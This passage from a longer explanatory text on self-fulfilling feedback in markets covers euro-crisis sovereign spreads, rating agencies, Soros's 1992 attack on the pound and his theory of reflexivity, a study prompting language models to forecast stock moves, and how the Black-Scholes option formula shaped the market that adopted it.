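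The control group is the best part of the study, because it makes a worldwide loss of appetite for risk an unlikely explanation. The figures for individual countries are less reliable. The method assigns the same quarterly effect to all four countries, so sentiment automatically makes up a larger share of the rise in Spain's spread, which was much smaller than the rise in Greece's. The unexplained effect also includes any bad news that the measured fundamentals missed, such as hidden losses at banks that a government might have to rescue. But panic can itself raise debt and slow growth, and the method would then attribute some of the effect of panic to fundamentals.

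Investors also became more sensitive to debt. After 2008, a debt-to-GDP ratio 10 percentage points higher was associated with a spread about 1.2 percentage points higher in the euro area, but only about 0.25 points higher in the control group. Before the crisis, debt had made almost no difference to spreads in either group. De Grauwe and Ji see this as further evidence that countries without their own currency are fragile. It could also mean that investors had underestimated the risk of euro-area debt before 2008 and then corrected their mistake.

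Bocola and Dovis looked for signs of investor panic in the maturity of the debt that a government chooses to issue. A government that fears a failed auction should issue longer bonds, so that less debt falls due at once. If its real problem is a weak economy, their model implies that it should issue shorter ones. Investors know that short-term debt makes overspending more expensive for future governments, so they accept a lower rate on it. Governments have sometimes behaved as if they feared that investors would refuse to refinance their debt. Russia, for example, issued 30-year bonds in June 1998, a few weeks before it defaulted. Italy instead shortened the average maturity of its new bonds from 8 years in 2009 to 5.5 in 2012.

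Long-term bonds also become more expensive to issue in a crisis, which could have pushed Italy towards shorter ones even if it feared a failed auction. Bocola and Dovis allowed for this and found the increase in cost too small to explain the shift to shorter bonds. They estimated that the risk of lenders refusing to refinance Italy's debt accounted for only 13% of its spread, on average, between 2008 and 2012.

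The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. De Grauwe and Ji count as sentiment every movement that fundamentals do not explain. Bocola and Dovis measure only the risk that Cole and Kehoe described, and say that their analysis does not cover Calvo's loop between interest rates and debt. Neither study separately measures the fear of a euro break-up, which Draghi emphasised. Bocola and Dovis's figure is also an average over more than four years, including calm periods, whereas De Grauwe and Ji explain the rise since early 2008.

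They also treat unexplained jumps in spreads differently. Italy's spread jumped in the third quarter of 2011, although its output had barely changed. De Grauwe and Ji would count such a jump as sentiment if it was common to the core countries. Bocola and Dovis's model leaves most of it unexplained, as measurement error, and their 13% is a share of only the part of the spread that the model explains. When Bocola and Dovis dropped the data on maturity, the model fitted the jump better, and most of the improvement came from the fear of a failed auction. But the model then implied that the average maturity of Italy's debt should have risen by half a year in 2011, when it fell by 0.2 years. Their low estimate therefore depends on interpreting the shorter maturity of Italy's debt as a sign that its treasury was not worried about refinancing.

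The 13% also counts only the risk of a refusal in the model's next period. Bocola and Dovis separately calculated what would have happened if OMT had removed this risk permanently and done nothing else. The table compares the result with the actual change in Italy's spread since the second quarter of 2012, in percentage points.

| Quarter | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2012 | −0.88 | −1.69 |
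| First quarter of 2013 | −1.37 | −1.10 |
| Second quarter of 2013 | −2.15 | +0.60 |

The model's spread in the second quarter of 2012 was 2.5 points, so the first predicted fall would have cut it by about two-thirds. By this measure, the fear of a future refusal mattered far more than one would infer from the 13% figure, and the two studies differ less than they appear to.

The predicted spread then rises again because the Italian economy was getting worse, while the actual spread kept falling. Bocola and Dovis take this as evidence that investors also expected the ECB to bail Italy out. But a fading fear that Italy would leave the euro, or an end to Calvo's loop, could also have lowered the actual spread. Their test shows that OMT did more than prevent failed auctions, but it cannot identify what else OMT did.

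### Did rating agencies help cause the crisis?

On 6 May 2010 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, complained in a joint letter that an agency had downgraded Greece before the size of its rescue package was known. They asked what role rating agencies played in "propagating crises".

The economists Manfred Gärtner and Björn Griesbach estimated how far each country's rating should have fallen between 2009 and 2011, given its economy and public finances. The table shows their results as reported in the University of St. Gallen's *Rating agencies and the debt crisis*.

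| Country | Notches lost | Notches justified |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 12 | 0.14 |
| Portugal | 8 | 0.5 |
| Ireland | 7 | 1.5 |
| Spain | 3 | 0.5 |

The university concludes that the agencies bear central responsibility for the crisis. The figure for Greece is hard to believe, because even De Grauwe and Ji, who are sympathetic to the idea of self-fulfilling crises, attributed about 60% of the rise in Greece's spread to worsening fundamentals. In March 2012 Greece imposed heavy losses on its private bondholders, so the final rating of CCC was a good forecast. A supporter of Gärtner and Griesbach could reply that the downgrades helped cause the default.

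Gärtner and Griesbach's larger argument, in *Rating Agencies, Self-Fulfilling Prophecy and Multiple Equilibria* (2017), is that ratings and interest rates affect each other in a loop. They estimated the effects in both directions and found that the effect of ratings on interest rates was nonlinear and strong enough to permit multiple equilibria. In the good equilibrium, ratings are excellent and interest rates are low.

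The effect of a mistaken downgrade depends on how strongly interest rates respond to ratings. Suppose an agency lowers a country's rating by one notch for every percentage point that its interest rate rises. If each lost notch adds 0.3 points to the rate, a mistaken one-notch downgrade leads to a further downgrade of 0.3 notches, then 0.09, and so on, for a total of about 1.4. If each lost notch adds 1.2 points, every downgrade leads to a larger one. The same mistake could therefore ruin a country with a low rating but not one with a high rating, if interest rates respond more strongly at the bottom of the scale.

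*Equilibrium Rating and Debt Crises* (Holden, Natvik and Vigier, 2016) models a credit rating agency that cares only about making correct predictions. In the model, lenders decide whether to refinance a government, which avoids default if its reserves cover the loans they withdraw. Each lender has some private information about the reserves, and so does the agency, which publishes a rating of good or bad. It chooses the rating that is more likely to come true once lenders have seen it.

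Suppose lenders are short of cash and will refinance a borrower only if they are at least 80% sure of repayment. The rating agency is more lenient, because it can rate a borrower good when repayment is just more likely than default. A bad rating therefore alarms lenders more than a good one reassures them. When lenders have plenty of cash and will accept more risk than the agency, good ratings have more influence than bad ones. The agency therefore makes default more likely when the risk is already high and less likely when it is low.

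The agency's wish to be right adds to the effect. In a crisis, a bad rating does more than a good one to bring about what it predicts, so even an unbiased, careful agency gives more bad ratings than a private observer with the same information would. Holden and colleagues also doubt that governments could solve the problem by making agencies more generous in a crisis, because lenders would know about the pressure and discount the ratings. In Manso's model of companies, honest agencies had more room to help because they could choose the milder of two accurate ratings.

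These models show how agencies could have made the crisis worse, but the evidence that they did is mixed. In *Rating Agencies*, Url (2012) examined rating changes for four countries on Europe's periphery from 1994 to 2011 and found no evidence of a vicious circle of downgrades and rising interest rates. Changes in investors' appetite for risk explained more than half of the variation in the gap between a country's yields and those of a safe country. However, most of those years were calm, so the data would contain little evidence of a loop that starts only when ratings are already low.

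The effect of ratings on spreads is also hard to separate from the effect of spreads on ratings. De Grauwe and Ji left ratings out of their regressions because agencies tend to react to spreads. Researchers studying the euro crisis have no equivalent of Moody's 2010 conversion of municipal ratings. Downgrades can also raise yields through cliff effects, even when investors learn nothing from them.

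### Italy in 2020 and Britain in 2022

On 12 March 2020, as the pandemic spread through Italy, Draghi's successor, Christine Lagarde, told reporters that the ECB was "not here to close spreads". Italian yields jumped within minutes. Lagarde qualified the remark the same day, and yields fell back after the ECB announced €750 billion of bond purchases the following week. Because Italy's finances had not changed during the press conference, the episode suggests that Italian yields still depended on what investors thought the ECB would do, almost eight years after Draghi's speech.

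Britain's bond crisis of September 2022 complicates De Grauwe and Ji's contrast between countries with and without their own currencies. After the government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, long-term yields rose so fast that pension funds had to sell bonds to meet collateral calls, which pushed yields up further. The Bank of England stepped in with temporary bond purchases, and yields fell sharply the same day. Britain's control of its currency did not prevent the spiral, but it gave the country a central bank ready to stop it within days.

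## George Soros, reflexivity, and the currency markets of 1992 and 1993

In September 1992, the Bank of England tried to hold up the pound and failed within a day. The investor George Soros had bet about $7 billion against the currency, and his profits made him so famous that traders began to act on what he said. Soros also had a theory, which he called reflexivity, of how investors' opinions change the things they are about. He published it in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) and restated it in a 2013 article, *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*.

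### How a price can change what it measures

Soros starts from the propositions that people never perfectly understand a situation they take part in (fallibility) and that they change the situation by acting on their imperfect views (reflexivity). Whether it is raining doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but saying "I love you" may change the feelings of the person who hears it, and their response may change the speaker's.

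A mistaken share price can change the profits it is supposed to reflect. Soros complains that behavioural economists explain how investors' errors distort prices but neglect how distorted prices affect companies.

Suppose a mortgage lender has 10 million shares and $100 million of capital, on which it earns 10% a year. Investors expect growth, so they pay 20 times earnings for the shares. The lender twice sells 5 million new shares at the current price and lends out the money, still earning 10%.

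| | Shares | Capital | Earnings per share | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million | $100 million | $1.00 | $20.00 |
| After the first sale | 15 million | $200 million | $1.33 | $26.67 |
| After the second sale | 20 million | $333 million | $1.67 | $33.33 |

Earnings per share have grown by two-thirds, although the lender is no better at lending. They grew because new shareholders paid twice the existing capital per share. If investors had not expected growth and had paid only $10 a share, earnings per share would have stayed at $1.

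Soros divides such a boom into stages. At first few investors notice the rising earnings. Once more of them notice, their buying raises the share price, and each sale of new shares lifts earnings further. A bad quarter may test their confidence, and if the shares recover, investors become surer than before. Eventually the price is so far above what the loans could justify that people recognise the mistake. In the "twilight" that follows, many keep their shares without believing in them. Then the price falls and the process runs in reverse, usually faster, because investors who bought with borrowed money have to sell. Investors become too pessimistic, and prices partly recover.

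If investors in the example decide to pay only 10 times earnings, the share price halves to $16.67, even though no borrower has defaulted. The price then equals the capital behind each share, so selling more shares can no longer raise earnings per share. Buyers of the new shares have lost about $67 million, and the original owners have gained the same amount.

The lender's loans can add a second feedback loop. Easy credit raises house prices, which makes existing loans look safer and encourages more lending. Soros applied similar reasoning to real-estate investment trusts in a 1970 investment note. The trusts boomed in the early 1970s and crashed in the middle of the decade.

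Economists usually expect beliefs and outcomes to settle at a fixed point. Soros regards this as an extreme case because feedback can also drive beliefs and reality apart for years.

### The attack on the pound

Members of the European exchange-rate mechanism (ERM) kept their currencies within set limits against one another. Britain joined in 1990 to bring down inflation and had to keep the pound above 2.778 German marks. By 1992 Germany was keeping interest rates high to restrain its economy after reunification, while Britain was in recession and wanted lower rates. Speculators doubted that the British government would defend the pound by raising interest rates, which would make mortgages more expensive.

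Soros's funds borrowed and sold about $7 billion of sterling and bought $6 billion of marks, as Jaffe and Machan (1992) reported in *How the market overwhelmed the central banks*. The funds also bought up to $500 million of British shares, which often rise after a devaluation. They needed only $1 billion of collateral for all their positions.

On Tuesday 15 September 1992, after the London market had closed, Helmut Schlesinger, the president of the German central bank, spoke to two newspapers. He said that a broader realignment of currencies would have been more effective than Italy's devaluation of the lira the previous weekend, and did not rule out further pressure on exchange rates. One of the newspapers sent a summary to the news agencies before the bank authorised it. Soros later called the remarks a "clarion call for everyone to get out of sterling". The pound fell below its floor overnight.

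The Bank of England began buying pounds openly at about 8 a.m. on Wednesday and had spent over £1 billion by 9, according to Naef's *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, which draws on the Bank's archives. At 11 a.m. it announced a rise in interest rates from 10% to 12%, and early in the afternoon it announced a second rise, to 15%, effective the next day. The Independent's *The Sterling Crisis* recorded that share prices promptly rallied, because traders thought the government would have to devalue and could then cut rates. By the end of the day the Bank had spent $22 billion. That evening the chancellor, Norman Lamont, suspended Britain's membership of the ERM and cancelled the second rise. The pound fell to 2.70 marks in New York, about 3% below its floor.

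The pound's losses later reached about 10%. Jaffe and Machan put the September profits of Soros's funds at $1.5 billion. A 10% fall in the pound and a 7% rise in the mark would account for about $1.1 billion of those profits. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) estimated the government's loss at £3.3 billion.

Other hedge funds and several large American banks were also selling the pound, so Soros did not cause its fall alone. Even if his funds had sold all their sterling on the Wednesday, they would have supplied less than a third of what the Bank bought.

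Naef thinks Schlesinger's remarks set off the crisis. An index of pressure on the pound, which combines changes in the exchange rate, interest rates and the Bank's purchases, stood at 2.5 on Tuesday, lower than on one day in August. It reached 49.7 on Wednesday, but it partly measures the Bank's efforts to support the pound. The pound had also fallen by more than 1% on Tuesday, before the remarks, despite $788 million of support. Naef estimated that there would have been far less pressure without the remarks, but a model fitted mainly to quieter days can't be expected to predict a run.

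Schlesinger's opinion was informative because he ran the central bank whose support for the pound was in doubt. Soros had less to learn from it than most because he had met Schlesinger in Basel a week earlier. Naef reports that the meeting convinced Soros that the pound and the lira would soon fall.

The pound stayed low, but its fall also changed the conditions that determine a currency's value. Interest rates were down to 9% by 22 September (Hansard, 1992), and lower rates make a currency less attractive to hold. The pound's failure to recover therefore cannot show that it would have had to fall even without the attack.

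France survived a similar attack. Its central bank spent $35 billion between 17 and 25 September, more than Britain had, and bought all of it back over the next 23 trading days at a small profit. France was more committed to the ERM than Britain and had more help from Germany. French voters also narrowly approved the Maastricht Treaty, the plan for a common currency, on 20 September.

### Why some attacks succeed

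In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, Obstfeld (1995) explained how the same currency could either survive or collapse. A government weighs the value of a fixed exchange rate against the pain of defending it. Speculation increases that pain, especially when unemployment is high, and may lead the government to abandon the fixed rate. Speculators can therefore be right whichever outcome they expect, as in a sovereign debt panic.

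In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) adopted Obstfeld's division of currencies into three groups. Some will fall even if nobody attacks, some are so close to their market value that an attack would not be profitable, and the rest are "ripe for attack". But currencies in the ERM had been ripe for attack for at least two years before 1992, so this division could not explain the timing of the attacks.

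Morris and Shin showed that the outcome becomes predictable if each speculator has slightly different private information about the economy. In a simplified version, a speculator gains 10 if the currency falls and pays 2 to take part either way, so attacking breaks even at a 20% chance of success. A speculator who is undecided about attacking cannot tell whether the others are more or less pessimistic, so any share of attackers, from none to all, seems equally likely. If it takes at least 80% of speculators to break the currency's fixed rate, the chance of success is therefore 20%. The currency will fall if a smaller share is enough to break the rate, and survive if a larger share is needed.

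The same arithmetic suggests why high interest rates did not save the pound. On the Wednesday, overnight rates reached about 100% a year, so borrowing pounds for a day cost roughly 0.3%. A speculator who expected a 10% fall needed only a 3% chance of success to break even. In the simplified model, the pound would have survived only if it could withstand an attack by 97% of speculators.

Morris and Shin add that the amount of information speculators have matters less than how public it is. Schlesinger's remarks, like Meredith Whitney's downgrade of Citigroup, could therefore have set off selling even if most traders had already guessed what he thought.

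### Soros's public opinions in 1993

By spring 1993, traders were watching Soros much as they had watched Schlesinger. In April, news broke that he had bought 10% of Newmont Mining, North America's largest gold producer, for almost $400 million. Gold rose $6.50 an ounce on Friday 23 April and another $6.30 on Monday, to $352.80, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gold Surges to 9-Month High on News of Mining Stake Sale*.

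Analysts quoted in The Northern Miner's *Gold stocks charge ahead as gold tops US$350* thought the Newmont deal had the biggest effect, but also mentioned a referendum in Russia and movements in currencies. Gold had already risen by about $14 since 10 March as investors worried about inflation. Sir James Goldsmith, who sold the Newmont shares, reportedly put $300 million of the proceeds into options that would gain if gold rose, so some of the price increase may have come from his buying and not from Soros's reputation.

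The gain did not quickly reverse. In August the Los Angeles Times' *Other News* (1993) relayed a report that Soros had bought 2 to 3 million ounces of gold bullion at about $345 an ounce and had sold all of it, probably at $385 to $395. Those prices imply a profit of $80 million to $150 million. The Independent reported a rumour that he had kept some of the gold, and warned that outsiders could not know whether he had been selling while posing as an investor.

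In June Soros wrote in the *Times* of London that he expected the mark to fall against all major currencies, and it did, as Torode (1993) noted in *The missionary in Mr Money*. Soros then attacked German interest rate policy in a speech in Budapest. Within about two weeks of the article, the dollar had risen by nearly eight pfennigs to 1.70 marks, so the mark had lost almost 5% against it. Torday and Eisenhammer (1993) reported in *The mighty mark loses its grip* that Soros had bet on a fall and cheerfully admitted it.

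If the mark normally moved 0.7% a day, random moves would typically add up to about 2.4% over 12 trading days, and the fall was around twice that. But other things could have moved the mark over those two weeks. Germany was in a deep recession with 4.2% inflation, and the American recovery was drawing money into dollars. At the start of the year, most banks had forecast a rate of 1.75 to 1.80 marks to the dollar by late 1993. Soros may have brought forward a fall that was coming anyway.

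In *Soros Moves Markets With Words*, New York traders told FX Week that Soros's opinions mattered because he managed some $8 billion. A forecast from someone with that much money is a clue to what he will buy or sell, so it can be worth following even if he has no special knowledge of Germany. Unlike the attack on the pound, neither episode of 1993 clearly changed the economic conditions behind the price, so they are better evidence of Soros's influence than of his theory of reflexivity.

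### Obvious or untestable?

Some critics call reflexivity obvious. Soros partly agrees, and credits Merton, Popper and John Maynard Keynes with earlier versions of the idea, but he argues that it deserves attention because economists ignored something so commonsensical. That was partly true when he published his first book. As late as 1994, Obstfeld complained in *The Logic of Currency Crises* that most research on such crises left out how governments respond to markets.

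Economists have since built many models, including Morris and Shin's, in which expectations help determine the outcome. But the speculators in that model understand the game they are playing, whereas the lender's shareholders in the earlier example misunderstand where its growth comes from. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, agree with Soros that standard models leave out mistakes that nobody can assign a probability to in advance. Their alternative allows for such mistakes and therefore makes fewer definite predictions.

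The theory is also hard to test. Soros does not say when each stage of a boom will begin or end, and he accepts that other forces may cut a boom short at any time. The theory therefore fits a boom that ends quietly as well as one that ends in a crash. He concedes that it is pseudo-scientific by the standard of Popper, his former tutor, who required scientific theories to make predictions that could prove false. He says the same of the theory that markets are efficient, and called his book *The Alchemy of Finance* for this reason.

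Soros answers that he tests his ideas by trading on them. He looks for differences between his expectations and market prices, and takes a loss when he finds he was wrong. His impressive record is weak evidence for the theory, because many people trade on theories of their own and we hear mostly from those who get rich. Soros could also have profited from the pound's fall by correctly judging British politics and Schlesinger's intentions, without any general theory of booms.

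### Teaching the theory to language models

*Reflexivity as Prompt* (Park, June 2026) tested whether knowing the theory improves forecasts. Park gave three language models monthly S&P 500 data from two boom-bust periods, 1996 to 2001 and 2004 to 2009, after removing the dates and rescaling the figures to make the models less likely to recognise the data. The models used the previous 36 or 60 months to predict whether the index would rise or fall in the next one.

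Every version of the instructions described the stages of a boom and bust. Park then added company earnings, an explanation of reflexivity, and an account of how reflexivity works at each stage. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions over all 144 months.

| Model and months of history | Prices only | With earnings | With reflexivity | With reflexivity at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
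| GPT-5, 36 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5, 60 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 | 56.2 | 56.2 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60 | 56.2 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 36 | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 60 | 54.9 | 57.6 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

Park concludes that the theory helps some models more than others, and that the differences between them are "not noise". The sample is too small to support that. Averaged over the six rows, explaining reflexivity improved accuracy by 0.2 percentage points over prices and earnings alone, and the full account improved it by 1 point. The largest gain, for GPT-5 with 60 months of history, was nine more correct forecasts out of 144. With 36 months of history, the same model became less accurate. The index rose in just over 60% of the months, so a forecaster who always predicted a rise would have beaten every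 score in the table.

Park also calculated what an investor would have earned by following the forecasts, adjusted for risk. Only five of the 24 combinations of model, history and instructions did better than holding the index, and one of those five did not include the explanation of reflexivity. The theory tended to help more in the 2004 to 2009 period, when falling asset prices damaged the banks. In the technology boom of the late 1990s, it often made the models predict a crash too early.

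The prices were historical, so the models' forecasts could not affect them, and the experiment tested reflexivity only as a description of booms and busts. Park suggests that future studies could tell a model that it is a participant in the market.

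## The Black-Scholes option formula and the market that adopted it

The Black-Scholes formula gives the price of an option to the cent, so economists can measure whether market prices moved closer to the formula's prices once traders began to use it. Soros's theory of reflexivity doesn't allow this test because it doesn't specify what any asset should cost. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published the formula in 1973. Robert C. Merton, whose father wrote the parable of the Last National Bank, published a more rigorous derivation the same year.

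### Pricing an option by hedging it

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike, on or before a certain date. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike. On its last day, a call with a strike of 100 is worth 20 if the share is at 120, and nothing if the share is at 80.

Black and Scholes combined the option with shares to work out what the call is worth a year before it expires, without forecasting the share price. Suppose a share now at 100 will be worth either 120 or 80 in a year, and interest rates are zero. A dealer sells one call with a strike of 100 and buys half a share. If the share rises, the half share is worth 60 and the dealer owes 20 on the call. If it falls, the half share is worth 40 and the dealer owes nothing. The dealer ends up with 40 either way. The half share cost 50, so the dealer breaks even by selling the call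 for 10, whatever the chance of the share rising. At 12 the dealer would make a riskless profit of 2, and competitors would undercut the price.

A real share can end the year at many different prices, so the dealer has to keep adjusting the number of shares as the price moves. The formula assumes that this adjustment is continuous. For a call on a share that pays no dividends:

call price = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

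d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

S is the share price, K the strike, T the time to expiry in years, r the riskless interest rate and σ the share's volatility (the standard deviation of its returns over a year). N(d) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below d. N(d₁) is also the number of shares the dealer should hold for each call sold.

If the share price and strike are both 100, the option lasts a year, the interest rate is zero and volatility is 20%, then d₁ is 0.1 and d₂ is −0.1. The option price is 53.983 − 46.017, or about 7.97. The table shows how changing each input affects this price.

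| Change | Price of the call |
|---|---|
| None | 7.97 |
| Share price of 101 | 8.52 |
| Strike of 110 | 4.29 |
| Two years instead of one | 11.25 |
| Interest rate of 5% | 10.45 |
| Volatility of 25% | 9.95 |

A trader can look up every input except volatility, which has to be forecast. Traders therefore often run the formula backwards to find the volatility that would produce the option's market price, called its implied volatility. If the call in the example trades at 9.95, its implied volatility is 25%.

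According to the model, all options on the same share with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strikes, because volatility is a property of the share and the share will follow only one path. If the call with a strike of 100 implies 25% and the call with a strike of 110 implies 20%, at least one of them is mispriced according to the model. Economists can therefore test the model without knowing the share's true volatility.

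### How Chicago's prices came to fit

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first modern options exchange, also opened in 1973, but its prices did not match the formula at first. Black and Scholes had already used a broker's diaries to test the formula on New York's small, informal options market and found only an approximate fit. MacKenzie (2003), in *An Equation and its Worlds*, notes that Scholes's student Dan Galai found larger discrepancies in early Chicago prices. By the second half of the 1970s, the discrepancies were too small to matter economically.

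Part of the reason was that traders used the formula to look for mispriced options. Black sold them printed sheets of theoretical prices, which they used for a strategy called spreading. Suppose a call with a strike of 100 trades at 9.95, an implied volatility of 25%, and a call with a strike of 110 trades at 4.29, an implied volatility of 20%. A trader sells the first and buys the second in a ratio of about two to three, so that gains and losses from small moves in the share price cancel out. If the market later settles on 20% for both, the first call drops to 7.97 and the trader gains on the calls sold. If it settles on 25%, the second call rises to 6.19 and the trader gains on the calls bought, so the trader does not need to know which volatility is right. These trades lower the first price and raise the second, which brings the two implied volatilities together.

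Mark Rubinstein, an economist who had traded on an options exchange, ran the most thorough early tests of the model (MacKenzie 2006, *An Engine, Not a Camera*). He used the Chicago exchange's records of trades from 1976 to 1978 and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each day, when other pressures distorted prices. Even then, an option's price was hard to determine. While Polaroid's shares stayed at $37.50, one call contract on them traded at $3.25, eight at $3.375 and one at $3.50. The highest price was almost 8% above the lowest, so Rubinstein compared the model with weighted averages of the prices.

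The model fitted well by the standards of social science, but calls that were close to expiry and had strikes above the share price cost more, relative to other calls, than it predicted. The fit was better for options on share indices, which began trading in the early 1980s. Athenarium's *Derivatives, marijuana and thalidomide*, a blog post that draws on MacKenzie's research with Yuval Millo, puts the typical deviation of these options from the model at under 1% by 1986, or less than 8 cents on an option worth $7.97.

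Rubinstein's tests compared implied volatilities at different strikes. Spreaders profited from differences between these volatilities, and their trades narrowed the differences. The model may therefore have passed its main test partly because traders were using it.

### Using a model and making it true

The price sheets alone do not establish Barnesian performativity, in which using a model makes the market behave more as the model describes. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, warns against setting too low a standard for performativity. People create markets by acting on ideas, so every market theory that anyone uses is performative in a weak sense, which is true but not very interesting.

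MacKenzie also rejects the opposite extreme, that any formula would have come true if famous economists had endorsed it. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that halved their prices, and everyone had adopted the result. The call worth 7.97 would have sold for 3.98. A trader could have bought it, hedged it by selling shares short, and made about 4 on average if the share's volatility was 20%. Sellers of options would have kept losing money until they abandoned the formula. The market's adoption of the real formula could make it more accurate only because the formula was roughly right to begin with.

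The formula changed the market through regulation as well as through spreading. Black and Scholes had assumed that trading costs nothing, that anyone can borrow at the riskless rate to buy shares, and that selling short carries no penalty. These assumptions were far from true in 1973. Commissions were high, and a Federal Reserve rule known as Regulation T prevented investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Regulators later made the borrowing assumption more accurate by exempting options dealers from that limit, as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the number the model itself prescribed for hedging.

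The formula also made options respectable. Several American states had once banned them, and many people regarded buying them as gambling. Burton Rissman, the Chicago exchange's lawyer, told MacKenzie that the formula "was really what enabled the exchange to thrive" because officials came to see options trading as efficient pricing. In earlier booms, options had tended to be overpriced, so buyers lost money and interest. Dealers who knew how to hedge could sell options for less, which enlarged the market and made trading cheaper.

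### October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. The S&P 500 index fell about 20%, and S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index at a set price on a later date, fell 29%. The Black-Scholes model assumes that share prices move smoothly and that their percentage changes roughly follow a bell curve. Under those assumptions, the probability of such a fall in the futures was about 1 in 10^160, according to a calculation MacKenzie cites.

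Portfolio insurance, an application of option theory, may have contributed to the crash. It was meant to keep a fund's value from falling below a chosen floor. A fund could get this protection by buying puts, but it could also imitate a put by trading according to the model. With the inputs of the earlier example, a fund that wants to protect the value of one share at 100 for a year should hold 0.54 of a share and keep the rest of its money in cash. Under the model, the fund sells as the price falls, cutting its holding to 0.33 of a share if the price soon drops to 90, and to 0.15 if it drops to 80.

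One small fund can do this without affecting anyone. But if many large funds follow the same rule, their sales lower the price, and the lower price requires them to sell more. The presidential task force that investigated the crash found that portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion worth of index futures on 19 October, more than 40% of the volume excluding trades by the exchange's own floor traders. They also sold almost $2 billion of shares, just under a tenth of that day's trading in New York.

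These are large shares of the selling, but they do not show how far prices would have fallen without portfolio insurance. Other investors were selling too, some because they knew that portfolio insurers would have to sell. Stock prices also crashed in countries where hardly anyone used the technique. MacKenzie concludes that it seems impossible to determine how much portfolio insurance worsened the crash.

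If portfolio insurance did play a large part in the crash, the crash is an example of what MacKenzie calls counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the market behave less as the model describes. Portfolio insurance assumed that a fund can always trade at the current price without changing it. The more money funds put into it, the less accurate that assumption became. In terms of the fixed-point argument, the model was a good guide to prices only when few people acted on it.

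### The skew

Before the crash, index options had nearly the same implied volatility at every strike. Since then, options with low strikes have had higher implied volatilities than those with high strikes, a pattern that traders call the skew. *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree* illustrates it with S&P 500 options on 31 January 1994, more than six years after the crash.

The skew makes protection against a crash more expensive. With the share at 100, a one-year put with a strike of 80 pays out only if the share loses more than a fifth of its value. At a volatility of 20%, the formula gives a price of 1.19. At an implied volatility of 30%, the put costs 3.53, about three times as much.

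Traders who have lived through a crash have good reason to charge more for such puts. But MacKenzie cites research suggesting that the skew is larger than needed to correct for extreme falls being more common than a bell curve predicts. He suggests, tentatively, that options traders were also protecting their market as a whole. The crash had brought enough dealers close to bankruptcy to threaten the exchanges' existence, and higher prices for crash protection give dealers a larger cushion against losses.

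For MacKenzie, the skew helps to answer the objection that the formula was simply the correct way to price options and that traders gradually learned this in the 1970s. If that were all, prices should have stayed close to the formula, but they fitted it for about a decade and then moved away. Share prices had also crashed in 1929, so the danger of a crash already existed in the calm markets before 1987. Traders in those years who charged the same implied volatility for crash protection as for other options were probably charging too little, and their reliance on a common formula helps explain why so many did so at once.

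The skew also limits how much one can claim for the formula. Option prices came to resemble the model's prices, but the underlying share prices never followed the smooth path the model assumes. MacKenzie himself writes that the theory "did not make itself wholly or permanently true".

### Would prices have converged anyway?

Trading became much cheaper after 1973, partly because of new technology and partly because economists and politicians who favoured free markets pushed for fewer restrictions. Lower trading costs would have narrowed the gaps between option prices and the formula even if the formula had done nothing to reduce those costs. If a spread costs 50 cents to trade, nobody will correct a 30-cent mispricing, but many traders will once the cost drops to 10 cents.

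In *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003), MacKenzie and Millo attribute the model's success both to changes in markets that made its assumptions more accurate and to its use in arbitrage (trading to profit from price discrepancies). The timing gives some support to the second cause, since prices came close to the formula's within a few years, while many of the conditions it assumes arrived more slowly. Even when trading is cheap, a trader also needs some method of comparing two options to judge which is overpriced, though it need not be the Black-Scholes formula.

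Haug and Taleb (2011), in *Option traders use (very) sophisticated heuristics, never the Black-Scholes-Merton formula*, argue that traders had such methods long before 1973, and that Black, Scholes and Merton found a new argument for a well-known formula rather than inventing one. They add that traders adjust the formula's volatility input to allow for extreme events, which contradicts the theory behind the formula. Wilmott defends Black and Scholes in *Science in Finance IX* but accepts that the formulae were around well before 1973.

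There is good evidence that early traders understood options. Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh compared the prices of warrants, which are similar to call options, on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange from 1909 to 1922 with the prices the formula would have given. They concluded that investors intuitively understood what determines an option's price about 60 years before Black and Scholes.

This makes it less surprising that the formula fitted roughly from the start, but it does not explain why the fit in Chicago began badly and then improved so much. The mathematician Edward Thorp had arrived at essentially the same formula in the 1960s, partly by guesswork. MacKenzie reports that Thorp and a colleague, Sheen Kassouf, regularly earned far more than the riskless rate by hedging warrants with shares. These profits would not have been available if other traders had already been pricing warrants as accurately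 as the formula did. It also matters little who invented the formula, because Black's printed sheets could have moved prices even if their numbers had come from someone else's equation.

Haug and Taleb's point about adjusting the volatility describes the market better after 1987 than before. When a trader uses a volatility of 30% for one strike and 20% for another, the formula is a way to quote prices and no longer determines them. MacKenzie agrees that traders would now rarely use the original model directly, so the two sides disagree mainly about the years from 1973 to 1987. Nobody can rerun those years without the formula, so the best evidence that it mattered is that the discrepancies that disappeared from the data were the ones traders had used it to remove.

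### A mathematical model of the feedback

Kleitsikas, Leonardos and Ventre (2025), in *Performative Market Making*, turned MacKenzie's idea into equations. They studied market makers, dealers who continuously offer both to buy and to sell an asset and who profit from the difference between the two prices. The price in their model changes according to

change in price = ε × (r − s) × time step + random noise

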